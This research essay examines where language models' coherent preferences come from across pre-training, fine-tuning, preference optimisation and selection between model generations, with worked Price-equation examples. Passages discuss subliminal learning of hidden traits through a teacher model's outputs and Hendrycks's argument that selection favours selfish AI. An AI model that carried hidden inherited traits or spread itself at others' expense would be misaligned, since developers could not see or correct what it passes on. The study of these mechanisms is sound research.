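Mazeika and colleagues find that more capable models have more coherent preferences, while Hägele and colleagues find that capability does not reliably make errors more coherent. These findings are compatible because the first study measures how well a model's choices agree with one another, and the second measures what share of a model's error on tasks with correct answers comes from variation in its answers. The second measure doesn't apply to a preference between a kayak and a mug, because there is no correct answer to which is better.

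The second measure is also a ratio, and it can rise while a model becomes more consistent:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 40% |
| Large | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 60% |

In this invented example, the large model's answers vary less than the small one's, with a variance of 0.06 instead of 0.20. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias has fallen even faster. If its answers about preferences also became steadier, those preferences would probably be more coherent too. But answers that never vary can still form preference cycles, so a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

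Mazeika and colleagues pooled 20 short answers to each question, which removes much of the scatter. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance likewise fell in proportion to the number of answers. But they point out that averaging is often impractical when a model acts in the world, since it usually can't undo an action and try again. A model could therefore give a very orderly ranking in a survey and still behave erratically over a long task.

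Customers pay for that kind of work, so developers have good reason to make it more reliable. In the exchange with RobertM, the research team writes that AI companies work hard to lower their models' overall error rate but put no meaningful pressure on the split between bias and variance. If so, competition would favour models that fail less often, whether they reduce bias or variance. This competition could also make models' answers about kayaks and mugs more consistent, even if no developer or customer cares what the models prefer.

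## Where in a training run could the coherence come from?

If training alone makes preferences coherent, the coherence could come from pre-training, which might give a model firmer knowledge of the outcomes it compares. It could also come from post-training, which might teach the model to answer as one assistant or reward its answers on a single scale.

Most experiments on these stages measure which values a model has, not how well those values fit together. If a model ranked a kayak above a mug and a mug above a pencil, training that reversed the ranking would change every preference among the three without making the model more or less coherent.

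### Pre-training and knowledge of outcomes

To predict text about kayaks well, a model has to learn roughly what they cost, where people use them and who wants one. A weaker model might associate kayaks with holidays when comparing one to a mug, and with drowning when comparing one to a bus ticket. A model with firmer knowledge draws on the same facts in both comparisons, so its choices should contradict one another less. Larger models predict text better, so this could also explain a rise in coherence with scale.

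But facts alone don't determine a ranking. Knowing that a kayak costs more than a mug is a reason to prefer the kayak only if price matters. The training text also comes from many people who want different things, and the model has to predict what all of them write. If it drew on a different writer for each answer, its choices could form cycles even though every writer was consistent, as with the three rotating orderings of kayak, mug and pencil. Pre-training could more easily produce a single ordering of outcomes when nearly all writers rank them the same way, as they do with more and less poverty.

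Mazeika and colleagues looked for signs of a preference ordering inside the models. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. The researchers trained *linear probes*, which multiply each of these numbers by a weight and add up the results, to predict the mean and variance of an outcome's utility. The probes predicted choices more accurately in larger models, approaching the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the choices.

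Each probe takes the hidden state for one outcome as input, without the alternative. If it still predicts the model's choices, then the hidden state for "You receive a kayak" contains much of what determines whether the model will pick the kayak, whatever the alternative is. We would expect this if the model gave each outcome a single value.

Part of the improvement, however, follows automatically from the fall in preference cycles. Like the directly fitted utilities, a probe can't reproduce a cycle, so it will do badly on a model with many cycles no matter what the hidden states contain. The narrowing gap between the probes and the directly fitted utilities is therefore more informative than the probes' accuracy. But larger models also have longer hidden states, which give a probe more numbers to predict from. A successful probe shows only that the hidden states contain the information.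 To find out whether the model uses it, researchers would have to alter the hidden states and see whether the model's choices change.

Models' utilities also grow more alike as their MMLU scores rise. Mazeika and colleagues measured this with *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of utilities are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The pattern held across model families, and as scores rose, utilities varied less among models with similar scores. The researchers suggest that the models converge because their pre-training data overlaps, but did not test this.

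Other causes would produce the same pattern. Developers post-train their models to be similar kinds of assistant, and some train on the outputs of the same older models. Weak models also answer less consistently, which makes their measured utilities noisier and less alike. Since the models in the study had all been post-trained, neither the probes nor the convergence can show at which stage the ordering arose. If models that had only been pre-trained did not converge, that would be evidence against the researchers' explanation.

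Pre-training could even lead a model to rank options coherently when it has no preference between them. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model forced to choose between saving lives in different countries may fall back on associations with the countries' names if it has no clear preference. They cite Khan and colleagues (2025), who added a neutral option and found that GPT-4o took it in every comparison. If the associations are stable, forced choices would still produce a coherent ranking.

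### How long do values from pre-training last?

Post-training often uses a *reward model*, which tends to give higher scores to answers that human raters prefer. Developers usually make one by further training an existing language model on pairs of answers that people have compared. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues examined whether reward models keep values from the language models they started as.

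Researchers gave ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer, then compared the ranks of words for *agency* (individual goals, such as "success" and "capability") with those of words for *communion* (relationships, such as "love" and "friends").

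Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When asked for the worst thing ever, the models showed the reverse pattern. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is small to medium by convention. If the rankings follow a bell curve, a random ranking from the family that ranked the words higher would be higher than one from the other family about 62% of the time.

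The difference arises before post-training. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assign to these words, both in the versions with only pre-training and in the instruction-tuned versions.

They also trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same data with the same settings, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap between the two narrowed at first, then stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed. With another dataset, reducing the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the others after 100,000 pairs.

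These results are some evidence against the idea that overlapping pre-training data makes values converge. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, "Freedom" was more characteristic of Llama and "Love" of Gemma, and the gap generally widened as the models grew. But two models can differ on this contrast and still agree on most of Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes.

The gap may also widen because of how it is measured. For each word, Christian and colleagues multiply the average of the two models' probabilities by the logarithm of their ratio. If one model answers "Freedom" 30% of the time and the other 10%, the score is 0.2 × ln 3, or 0.22. If the figures are 60% and 20%, the ratio is the same but the score doubles to 0.44. Larger models that concentrate their answers on fewer words could therefore show a wider gap even if their relative preferences hadn't changed.

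The study provides good evidence that pre-training leaves lasting differences in values. Its method can't detect preference cycles, because ranking words by their scores always produces an ordering.

### Learning to answer as one assistant

Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. If the examples all come from one kind of helpful assistant, a model that used to imitate many writers learns to imitate mainly that assistant. Its preferences could then follow one ordering instead of several, even if no example compares two outcomes. This explanation would be much weaker if models with only pre-training already had equally coherent preferences.

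*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how values change at this stage. The researchers fine-tuned four pre-trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and answers. At regular checkpoints, the researchers asked the models 550 questions about 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the topic.

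The models' expressed values shifted early in fine-tuning, toward the views most common in the fine-tuning data. When the researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was already near its peak after 9% of the training steps. With Alpaca, neutral answers rose by only 1 point, while supportive ones rose by 15. This matches the datasets, since on the topics tested, about 72% of the WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

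These averages can't show whether the models became more coherent. Suppose one model always supports immigration on 25 questions and always opposes it on another 25, while a second model answers all 50 at random. Both would support immigration in about half of their answers, so their average stance would be the same, even though only the first answers consistently.

### Does a single score produce a single ordering?

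The next step, *preference optimisation*, trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which a rater preferred. Some methods use the pairs to train a reward model and then train the language model to get high scores from it. Such scores could push a model towards one ordering. According to the standard formula that Christian and colleagues set out, training changes the odds of one answer over another as follows:

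odds after training = odds before training × e^(β(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, and β sets how much the scores count.

Suppose a model chooses the kayak over the mug, the mug over the pencil and the pencil over the kayak, each 60% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, each with odds of 1.5. Now suppose that choosing the kayak always scores 2, the mug 1 and the pencil 0, and that β is 1. The odds of kayak over mug rise to 1.5 × e, or about 4.1, a probability of 80%, and so do the odds of mug over pencil. The odds of pencil over kayak fall to 1.5 × e⁻², or about 0.2, a probability of 17%, so the model now usually chooses the kayak over the pencil and its preferences no longer form a cycle.

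However, a reward model scores an answer to a particular question, so "the kayak" could score high against a mug and low against a pencil. The scores would then order the answers to each question without giving a single ordering of the outcomes, and training could even strengthen a cycle in the model's preferences. Training pushes towards one ordering only if the reward model scores the kayak about equally in every question, so the reward model itself would need fairly coherent preferences.

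Ordinary preference data may also contain little information about values. Bhatia and colleagues examined two public datasets and found that preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style, such as length and tone, and hardly at all in stance. They report that preference optimisation on these datasets barely changed the values set by supervised fine-tuning. This slightly understates the changes in their own figures. On climate change, support rose by 20 percentage points with one method (PPO) and 27 with another (SimPO), but by only 1 with a third (DPO).

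To test a stronger signal, the researchers created pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. This is probably because PPO penalises a model for moving away from its fine-tuned version.

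Preference optimisation can change a model's values a great deal, depending on the data and the method. If models with only supervised fine-tuning had as few cycles in their preferences as models that also went through preference optimisation, then preference optimisation could not be the main source of coherence.

### From mixed opinions to one-sided answers

Post-training examples can contradict each other, so it matters how a model learns from a mix of them. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built 11 training sets in which the share of one group's answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

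They trained three pre-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along five paths. One path used only supervised fine-tuning, and the other four followed it with DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), or both in either order. The *agreement score* is the share of a model's answers that match one group's majority, out of all the answers that match either group's.

On questions that the training examples covered in different words, every training path amplified the imbalance in the examples. If 70% of the examples came from one group, the model sided with that group on more than 70% of the questions. Amplification was weaker when the models reasoned before answering. DPO also made models confident in their answers whatever the mix of examples.

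This suggests how post-training might unintentionally make preferences more coherent. A model trained on a mixture of opinions leans towards the majority rather than simply reproducing the mixture. Its answers may also vary less, which by itself reduces preference cycles. However, Liu and colleagues did not count cycles, and siding with one group more often does not guarantee that a model's answers are consistent with each other.

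The models also shifted towards the more common group on questions that the training examples did not cover, but this shift was smaller and levelled off once either group supplied more than about 70% of the examples. The examples never showed the models how these questions were related to the ones they covered. Most likely, the models had learned from pre-training which opinions tend to go together, and post-training then influenced which side they took.

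Mazeika and colleagues report something similar for utilities. They trained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly, with members based on US census data, and its political bias fell even in scenarios outside the training data. Both results are consistent with pre-training supplying much of the structure and post-training selecting the values, though neither shows that the structure is free of cycles.

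Early stages of post-training can also affect how firmly a model holds its values. Liu and colleagues told Llama models to disregard earlier instructions and give the opposing group's answer. Two groups of these models had ended up with Democratic leanings in the same range. Those that had a neutral first stage switched on 39% of the questions where they had originally sided with Democrats, while those that had leaned Democratic from the start switched on only 14%.

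The researchers then used models with opposite leanings as teachers for smaller models. They trained these students only on the teachers' answers to 5,000 questions on common sense, general knowledge or mathematics, none of which asked for an opinion. In every combination tested, the students' political, religious or educational leanings differed in the same direction as their teachers'. Training on another model's answers can therefore pass on that model's values even when no example mentions them. The experiment didn't test whether coherence also transfers this way.

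### Later training can make a model less consistent

Graham and colleagues found that more training can reduce coherence, so coherence does not simply accumulate during training. They studied *narrow fine-tunes*, which are models trained further on one specialised kind of example. All of theirs came from GPT-4.1, which had already gone through post-training.

The researchers wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, so that they wouldn't count vagueness or indifference as incoherence. One asks whether someone who finds a wallet may keep the cash and post the wallet back. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another language model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time.

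They measured the spread of positions by *entropy*:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers that take position k. If all 20 answers take the same position, H is 0. If they split evenly between two positions, H is ln 2, or 0.69. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of positions, which is 1 in the first example and 2 in the second.

The 16 ordinary chat models averaged 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to write insecure code scored 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. When the researchers asked "Who are you?", GPT-4.1 took the same position all 20 times, but the fine-tuned version gave five incompatible identities.

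The insecure-code model had also lost some capability. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, it scored 78%, compared with 94% for GPT-4.1. When the researchers added written reasoning to its training examples, its score recovered to 93%, but its entropy fell by only 0.27, to about 0.62. Its answers still contradicted each other far more often than GPT-4.1's, so lost capability can't be the whole explanation.

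Two other fine-tunes were trained to answer economics questions with a left-wing or right-wing slant. Mixing unrelated harmless examples into their training data restored their consistency to the level of GPT-4.1. The researchers ran only a few such trials and do not consider them conclusive. Still, broad post-training data may help keep a model in one role, while narrow data may leave it switching between its old role and a new one.

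These results show that pre-training does not permanently set a model's consistency, since every fine-tune had the same pre-training as GPT-4.1. But the measure is closer to steadiness than to transitivity, and steady answers can still form preference cycles. Graham and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions resemble the material developers use in post-training, which may favour ordinary chat models.

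### Training for coherence directly

Developers could also train for coherence directly. Andrews (2026) proposes in *Revealed Rationality* that a model be penalised during training when its answers violate the conditions for having a utility function or consistent beliefs. For purchases, the penalty could be 1 minus the budget score that Chen and colleagues used to test GPT-3.5-Turbo. The score is calculated from the model's own answers, so nobody has to decide which purchases are correct.

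For beliefs, the penalty measures how much a trader could be sure of winning from the model. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance. If the model buys bets from a trader at those prices, it pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. The model spends $1.10 and gets back $1, so it loses 10 cents whether or not it rains.

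Andrews offers no experiment and stresses that a model could pass every such test while pursuing terrible goals. A developer who used a penalty like this, and applied it more thoroughly to larger models, would make coherence rise with scale by design. That rise would come from training, but it would not be a by-product of capability.

Andrews also cites evidence that coherence can be a by-product of training. Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model to forecast events and found that its probabilities offered fewer opportunities for a guaranteed profit, although the training did not target this. That makes sense for beliefs, because perfectly accurate probabilities are also consistent with one another. Preferences between a kayak and a mug have no correct answers that could make them consistent.

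Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, did train a model on coherent choices, but for another purpose. The model, Amazon's Chronos-2, forecasts series of numbers and is not a language model. They fine-tuned it on the purchases of artificial consumers, generated so that each consumer's choices fit some utility function. They then used it to predict the choices of 154 people in an economics experiment.

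Fine-tuning reduced the prediction error by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over longer horizons, even though only 20 of the 154 people made fully consistent choices. This shows that a model can learn useful patterns from coherent choosers, but the experiment did not test whether the model's own choices were coherent. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the consistency of the artificial consumers. Each of them spent the whole budget, for example, and learning that alone could improve the predictions.

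### What would checkpoints show?

The most direct way to locate the source of the coherence would be to give one model the same preference test at successive checkpoints. A brief search found no study that measures preference cycles or utility fit across checkpoints, or that compares them before and after post-training. Christian et al. and Bhatia et al. saved checkpoints but used them to track values.

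Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Main source of coherence | During pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better knowledge of outcomes | Rises gradually | Changes little | Changes little |
| Learning to answer as one assistant | Stays fairly low | Rises sharply | Changes little |
| Scores that favour one ordering | Stays fairly low | Changes little | Rises sharply |

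A sharp rise in coherence after supervised fine-tuning would be hard to interpret, because models also learn to answer questions in the required format at this stage. A pre-trained model might have a ranking of outcomes but continue the text instead of replying "A" or "B". Liu and colleagues began every training path with supervised fine-tuning for that reason. Researchers could reduce this problem by reading the probabilities of the two letters from the model's internal scores, as Buchanan and Foster did with open models, and by including a few answered examples in the prompt.

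The closest existing evidence comes from *Incoherent Values?*, which tested GLM-4.5 before and after post-training. The pre-trained version did far worse on strict monotonicity, but its win rates already changed smoothly as outcomes improved, often in the wrong direction. Post-training may therefore have had more effect on which versions of an outcome the model favoured than on how orderly its choices were. This is a single comparison, and it doesn't show how many preference cycles either version had.

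## What would selection across model generations need in order to produce the rise?

Training could add coherence at several stages, but developers also usually build a new model partly from older ones, reusing an earlier model's weights, its outputs or a recipe that worked before. If they build mainly on their more coherent models, coherence could also accumulate across generations. Most people who argue for such a process write about agents in general, so we have to work out what it would require of language models.

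### The case for selection

Both forces that Grace describes, processes that favour coherent agents and competition between agents, can act across model generations. One of her examples is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user pays $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes but doesn't allow morning visits, so the extra $1 a week is wasted. Even if the assistant never detects the waste, its makers and users have a reason to change it, and users could switch to a rival.

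In *Agency and Coherence*, imaginary replicators that never undo their own work leave more copies because they are more likely to reach situations that help them reproduce. At first, an incoherent replicator loses out only when it meets a situation that triggers its self-defeating reflexes. The pressure toward coherence grows as coherent replicators become common, because they can exploit incoherent ones deliberately, as the trader in a money pump does.

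In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection will shape AI systems because developers and users copy and imitate some of them more than others. He expects accurate, efficient and adaptable agents to spread. He expects selfish behaviour to spread with them, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense. He doesn't claim that selection favours coherent preferences, but an argument for that claim could start from the same premise.

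One objection is that people do the selecting. Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), likens AI development to domestication, in which breeders pick the traits they want, such as docility. Hendrycks replies to this kind of objection that developers under competitive pressure pick whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices amount to natural selection. The disagreement matters little for coherence, because on either view coherence spreads only if the models developers build on tend to be the coherent ones.

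Selection would matter more if AI systems began to reproduce without people choosing among them, because they could then exploit one another as the replicators do. In April 2026, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research announced a paper warning that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Boudry considers the warning overstated. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protective measures. Their argument is about how to act and doesn't show that such selection has already shaped today's models.

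### Why the pressure may stop short

A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* showed how a small gain in speed can outweigh a small amount of incoherence. Suppose a coherent agent takes 1 second per step, while a less coherent rival takes 0.99 seconds but goes wrong on 1% of its steps. The rival wins a race of n steps if it makes no mistakes, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. That probability is above 50% for races of up to 68 steps, so the rival wins most of them.

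The result depends on what customers reward. If they pay for correct results per hour, the rival produces 0.99ⁿ/0.99 times as many as the coherent agent on a task of n steps, which is fewer for any task longer than one step. But on a ten-step task, it produces only about 9% fewer. A developer might accept that in return for a model that is cheaper to train or better at writing code.

Grace herself says that an incentive for coherence doesn't guarantee it, and points out that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not made humans coherent. In the Allais paradox, for instance, many people choose between two pairs of lotteries in a way that no expected-utility function can fit.

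The force may not act on something without preferences. Grace's post criticises an earlier argument by Rohin Shah, who says in the comments that coherence arguments apply only to an agent that already cares about something. Grace agrees that the force probably disappears where there are no goals. A weak language model that always picks the first option, regardless of its content, may be such a case, since it has no preferences between outcomes for the force to reconcile.

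Selection pressure should also weaken as coherence rises. If a model's preferences form cycles in a third of all sets of three options, removing those cycles could noticeably improve its work. If they do so in only 1%, the improvement is probably too small for a developer to detect among the other differences between two models. Selection could therefore remove most of the contradictions and leave the rest.

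### Three requirements

Hendrycks bases his argument on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection. Applied to coherence, they are:

1. Models differ in coherence.
2. Successors resemble their predecessors in coherence.
3. More coherent models leave more successors.

Selection needs differences in coherence among the models that compete to be parents. Qwen2.5 0.5B contradicts itself much more than GPT-4o, but the two don't compete, since any developer building a leading model would choose GPT-4o. How much stronger models differ depends on the measure. In Buchanan and Foster's study of investments, all but one of the 12 models passed at least 95.7% of the transitivity checks, so selection would have little variation to act on. Scores for strict monotonicity in *Incoherent Values?* varied far more.

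In an appendix, Hendrycks states the conditions more strictly, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The trait must be part of the reason some individuals leave more successors, so a coincidence doesn't count. Successors must also retain the differences between their parents, without a bias in how they develop. Such a bias could cancel the effect of selection, for example if post-training pulled every model back to the same level of coherence.

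We can use these conditions to judge whether selection can act, but not how much of a rise it could explain. *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) criticizes Hendrycks for relying on verbal arguments where a formal model would help. Hendrycks does mention the Price equation, which describes how a trait's average changes between generations, and we can use it to separate the effect of selection from that of training.

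### The Price equation

Suppose we measure each model's coherence by held-out accuracy, the share of its majority choices that fitted utilities predict correctly. The Price equation is

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- z is a parent model's coherence.
- w is the number of successors that the parent leaves, and w̄ is the average number per parent.
- Δz̄ is the change in average coherence from the parents to the successors.
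- Cov(w, z) is the covariance between number of successors and coherence, which equals the average of w × z minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive if more coherent parents tend to leave more successors.
- Δz is the difference between a parent's coherence and the average coherence of its successors. E(wΔz) is the average of w × Δz over all parents, so a parent with many successors counts for more.

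The equation follows from the definition of an average. A parent with coherence z leaves w successors with an average coherence of z + Δz. The average over all successors, z̄′, is therefore E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Multiplying by w̄ gives

w̄z̄′ = E(wz) + E(wΔz)

Subtracting w̄z̄ from both sides turns the left side into w̄Δz̄ and E(wz) into Cov(w, z), which gives the Price equation.

In an invented example, three parent models with coherence 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 have 1, 1 and 2 successors respectively. Each successor starts with its parent's coherence and gains 0.05 in its own training.

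- The average coherence of the parents is 0.80, and the average number of successors is 4/3.
- Cov(w, z) = (1 × 0.70 + 1 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.90)/3 − 4/3 × 0.80 = 1.100 − 1.067 = 0.033
- E(wΔz) = (1 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.05)/3 = 0.067

Dividing both terms by 4/3 gives 0.025 from selection and 0.05 from training, a total rise of 0.075. As a check, the four successors have coherence 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.95, which average 0.875.

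In this example, selection accounts for a third of the rise. If every parent had left the same number of successors, the covariance would be zero and the average would have risen by 0.05. If the successors had gained nothing in training, the average would have risen by 0.025.

The equation is true whatever the causes, so it can't show why the most coherent parent left two successors. That parent may have been a better product, or its developer may have had more money. With only three parents, the result could also have been luck.

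### When successors only partly resemble their parents

In the example, successors inherit their parents' coherence in full. *Heritability* measures how much of a difference in coherence between parents appears, on average, between their successors. If one parent is 0.10 more coherent than another, and its successors are on average 0.05 more coherent than the other's successors, heritability is 0.5.

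Suppose successors inherit only half of their parent's difference from the average of 0.80, and still gain 0.05 in training. The successor of the 0.70 parent then starts at 0.75, the successor of the 0.80 parent at 0.80, and the two successors of the 0.90 parent at 0.85. After training, their coherence is 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.90, which averages 0.8625.

| Heritability | Lasting gain from selection | Gain in training | Total rise |
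|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.0625 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The covariance is the same in all three rows because the same parents leave the same numbers of successors. E(wΔz) changes because it now includes the loss when successors fall back towards the average, so it measures more than the effect of training. If heritability were zero, developers could always build on their most coherent model and gain no coherence from it.

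Hendrycks uses a much weaker condition for inheritance. He writes that it holds as long as earlier generations influence later ones in any way. In his lecture slides for *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024), he similarly notes that the correlation between versions of an agent is usually not zero. A nonzero correlation is enough for selection to have some effect, but a heritability of 0.02 would reduce the 0.025 in the example to 0.0005.

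If selection added 0.025 to average coherence each generation, it would take 12 generations to raise it from 0.60 to 0.90. Each generation would also need new differences in coherence, because selection can spread the most coherent existing model but can't improve on it.

### Selecting capability and getting coherence

Developers have little reason to select directly for coherent preferences, which hardly affected the quality of a model's work in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. But developers do compare models by capability. If coherence increases with capability, building on the more capable models will also raise coherence, which biologists call a *correlated response*.

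Suppose the three parents score 60, 70 and 80 on a benchmark, and coherence is 0.01 higher for each additional point. Their coherence is then 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, as before. The developer selects by benchmark score, without measuring coherence, and builds two successors from the model that scored 80 and one from each of the others. This raises the average benchmark score by 2.5 points and average coherence by 0.025, the same rise as before.

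Under Hendrycks's strict conditions, only capability evolves by natural selection here, because coherence doesn't affect how many successors a model has. The developer's choice of models still raises coherence, because coherence is correlated with capability. The Price equation can't distinguish this correlated response from direct selection for coherence, since it gives the same result for both.

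Across the models Mazeika and colleagues tested, the correlation between MMLU accuracy and held-out accuracy was 75.6%. If the relationship is linear, selection that raised MMLU accuracy by one standard deviation should raise held-out accuracy by about 0.76 standard deviations. This estimate assumes that the same relationship holds among the few models a developer chooses between, and that successors inherit both traits together.

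Successors might not inherit coding ability and coherence together. A model could get its coding ability from a new set of programming problems and its coherence from a consistent set of example conversations. If developers reuse only the programming problems to train the next model, it will inherit the coding ability without the coherence.

In all three of Buchanan and Foster's pairs of models, the larger model did worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If that reflects capability, selecting the more capable models would make choices less coherent on this measure.

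Correlated response also makes the two explanations harder to separate. If every training run that makes a model more capable also makes it more coherent, then training produces the coherence, and selection determines which capable models the next generation builds on.

### What copied weights pass on

Copying a model's weights is the most reliable form of inheritance, because an exact copy gives the same answers as the original and so has the same coherence. But Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that exact copies can't evolve, because selection has no differences to act on. If a developer copied only the model with coherence 0.90, the average would rise from 0.80 to 0.90 and then stay there.

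Developers usually train the copy further, which creates new differences but can also erase inherited ones. In Graham and colleagues' study, training GPT-4.1 on insecure code made its answers far less consistent, whereas Christian and colleagues' reward models kept some of the value differences between their parent models. So inherited weights influence a successor's values but don't guarantee consistent answers.

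The largest study of inheritance between models, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. It uses the site's records of which models derive from which to draw family trees. The number of successors varies a great deal between models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 descendants, but only two of its 18 direct children have children of their own.

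Laufer and colleagues compared the text that developers attach to their models, including labels for licence, language and task. Related models had more similar labels than models picked at random. About 15% of models had a different licence from their parent, and 23% had a different task. Most changes went in one direction, for instance from support for many languages to support for English alone.

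Models with the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled that parent. If each child changed at random, we would expect the opposite, because siblings would differ by two sets of changes and a parent and child by only one. Laufer and colleagues infer that children tend to change in the same direction. The gain of 0.05 in the Price example has the same effect, since two successors of one parent end up equal to each other but 0.05 above their parent.

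Part of the resemblance between siblings may be an artefact of the labels. A fine-tuned model's labels include the name of its parent, so siblings share a label that the parent lacks. These labels would make siblings look more alike if the researchers left them in. Software also writes many of the descriptions of fine-tuned models, which makes those descriptions similar too.

Either way, these traits are weak evidence about coherence. A developer can change a model's licence without changing how the model behaves. The study shows that records of descent exist for a huge number of models and that related models tend to share some traits, but it didn't test how any of the models choose between outcomes.

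### What passes through a model's outputs

A model trained on another model's outputs can inherit preferences that are never mentioned in those outputs. The student models in Liu and colleagues' study inherited political leanings this way. Cloud and colleagues named this *subliminal learning*. In their experiments, a teacher model with a particular trait generated sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered the sequences for format and trained a student model on them, and the student acquired the trait.

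Cloud and colleagues tested only one such step. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the chain to ten steps in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had each continue 30,000 number sequences. They discarded any output that contained words, then trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on the rest. Each new copy generated the numbers used to train the next.

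To measure the preference, they gave each model 20 questions that asked it to choose an animal and counted the answers that mentioned owls. The original Qwen model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, while the teachers always did. The average rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and to 21.1% in the tenth. After the first generation, each generation's rate was therefore about 90% of the previous one's, on average.

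Every model in these lineages had exactly one successor, so there was no selection. The covariance term in the Price equation is zero, and the whole decline comes from the transmission term, E(wΔz). If coherence declined this way, selection would have to offset the loss in each generation before it could produce any rise.

The experiment may not represent how developers usually train models. Vo and colleagues used *low-rank training*, which adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights. According to their review of earlier work, one team found that subliminal learning disappears when training adjusts all the weights, and another found it reliably only with low-rank training. Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student must start from the same model or at least behave alike. Vo and colleagues also chose two of their three teachers because most of those teachers' outputs passed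 the filter. In another lineage, the teacher answered mostly in words, so few of its outputs passed and the trait disappeared.

Whether the models expressed the preference also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Without Qwen's default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the teachers' did. A survey that used other instructions might therefore miss an inherited preference.

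A preference for owls is only one preference, and coherence depends on how well many preferences fit together. If a student inherits some of its teacher's preferences and keeps its own on everything else, it could end up less coherent than the teacher and less coherent than it was before.

### Drift and mixed parentage

When a model learns from a limited sample of another's outputs, its preferences can also change by chance. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) presents a simple model of this process that matches *genetic drift*, the random change in how common a gene is in a finite population. Each child model learns from a finite sample of its parent's outputs, so rare outputs tend to disappear over the generations.

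Drift could make a lineage more decisive without making it more coherent. Suppose a model ranks all outcomes in one order and, for every pair, follows that order in 80% of its answers. A successor trained on a sample of those answers might follow it 77% of the time for one pair and 84% for another. After enough generations, every pair settles at either 100% or 0%. Without selection or training gains, the average stays at 80%, so about 80% of pairs end up following the original order and 20% reverse it.

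Decisiveness has now risen from 80% to 100%. But if the pairs drift independently, 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of sets of three form a cycle, the same rate as among single answers at the start. If researchers count majorities of 20 answers instead, the rate rises from about 0.2% to 16%. In this example, drift could therefore explain a rise in decisiveness but not a fall in preference cycles. Real models don't store each pair separately, so their preferences probably drift less independently.

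Adding human-written data to each generation limits drift. In Gilestro's simple model, ten real samples per generation preserve about 95% of the original diversity, however many machine-written samples the next model also learns from. He cites documented cases in which earlier models wrote more than 98% of the data used to train models to behave as intended.

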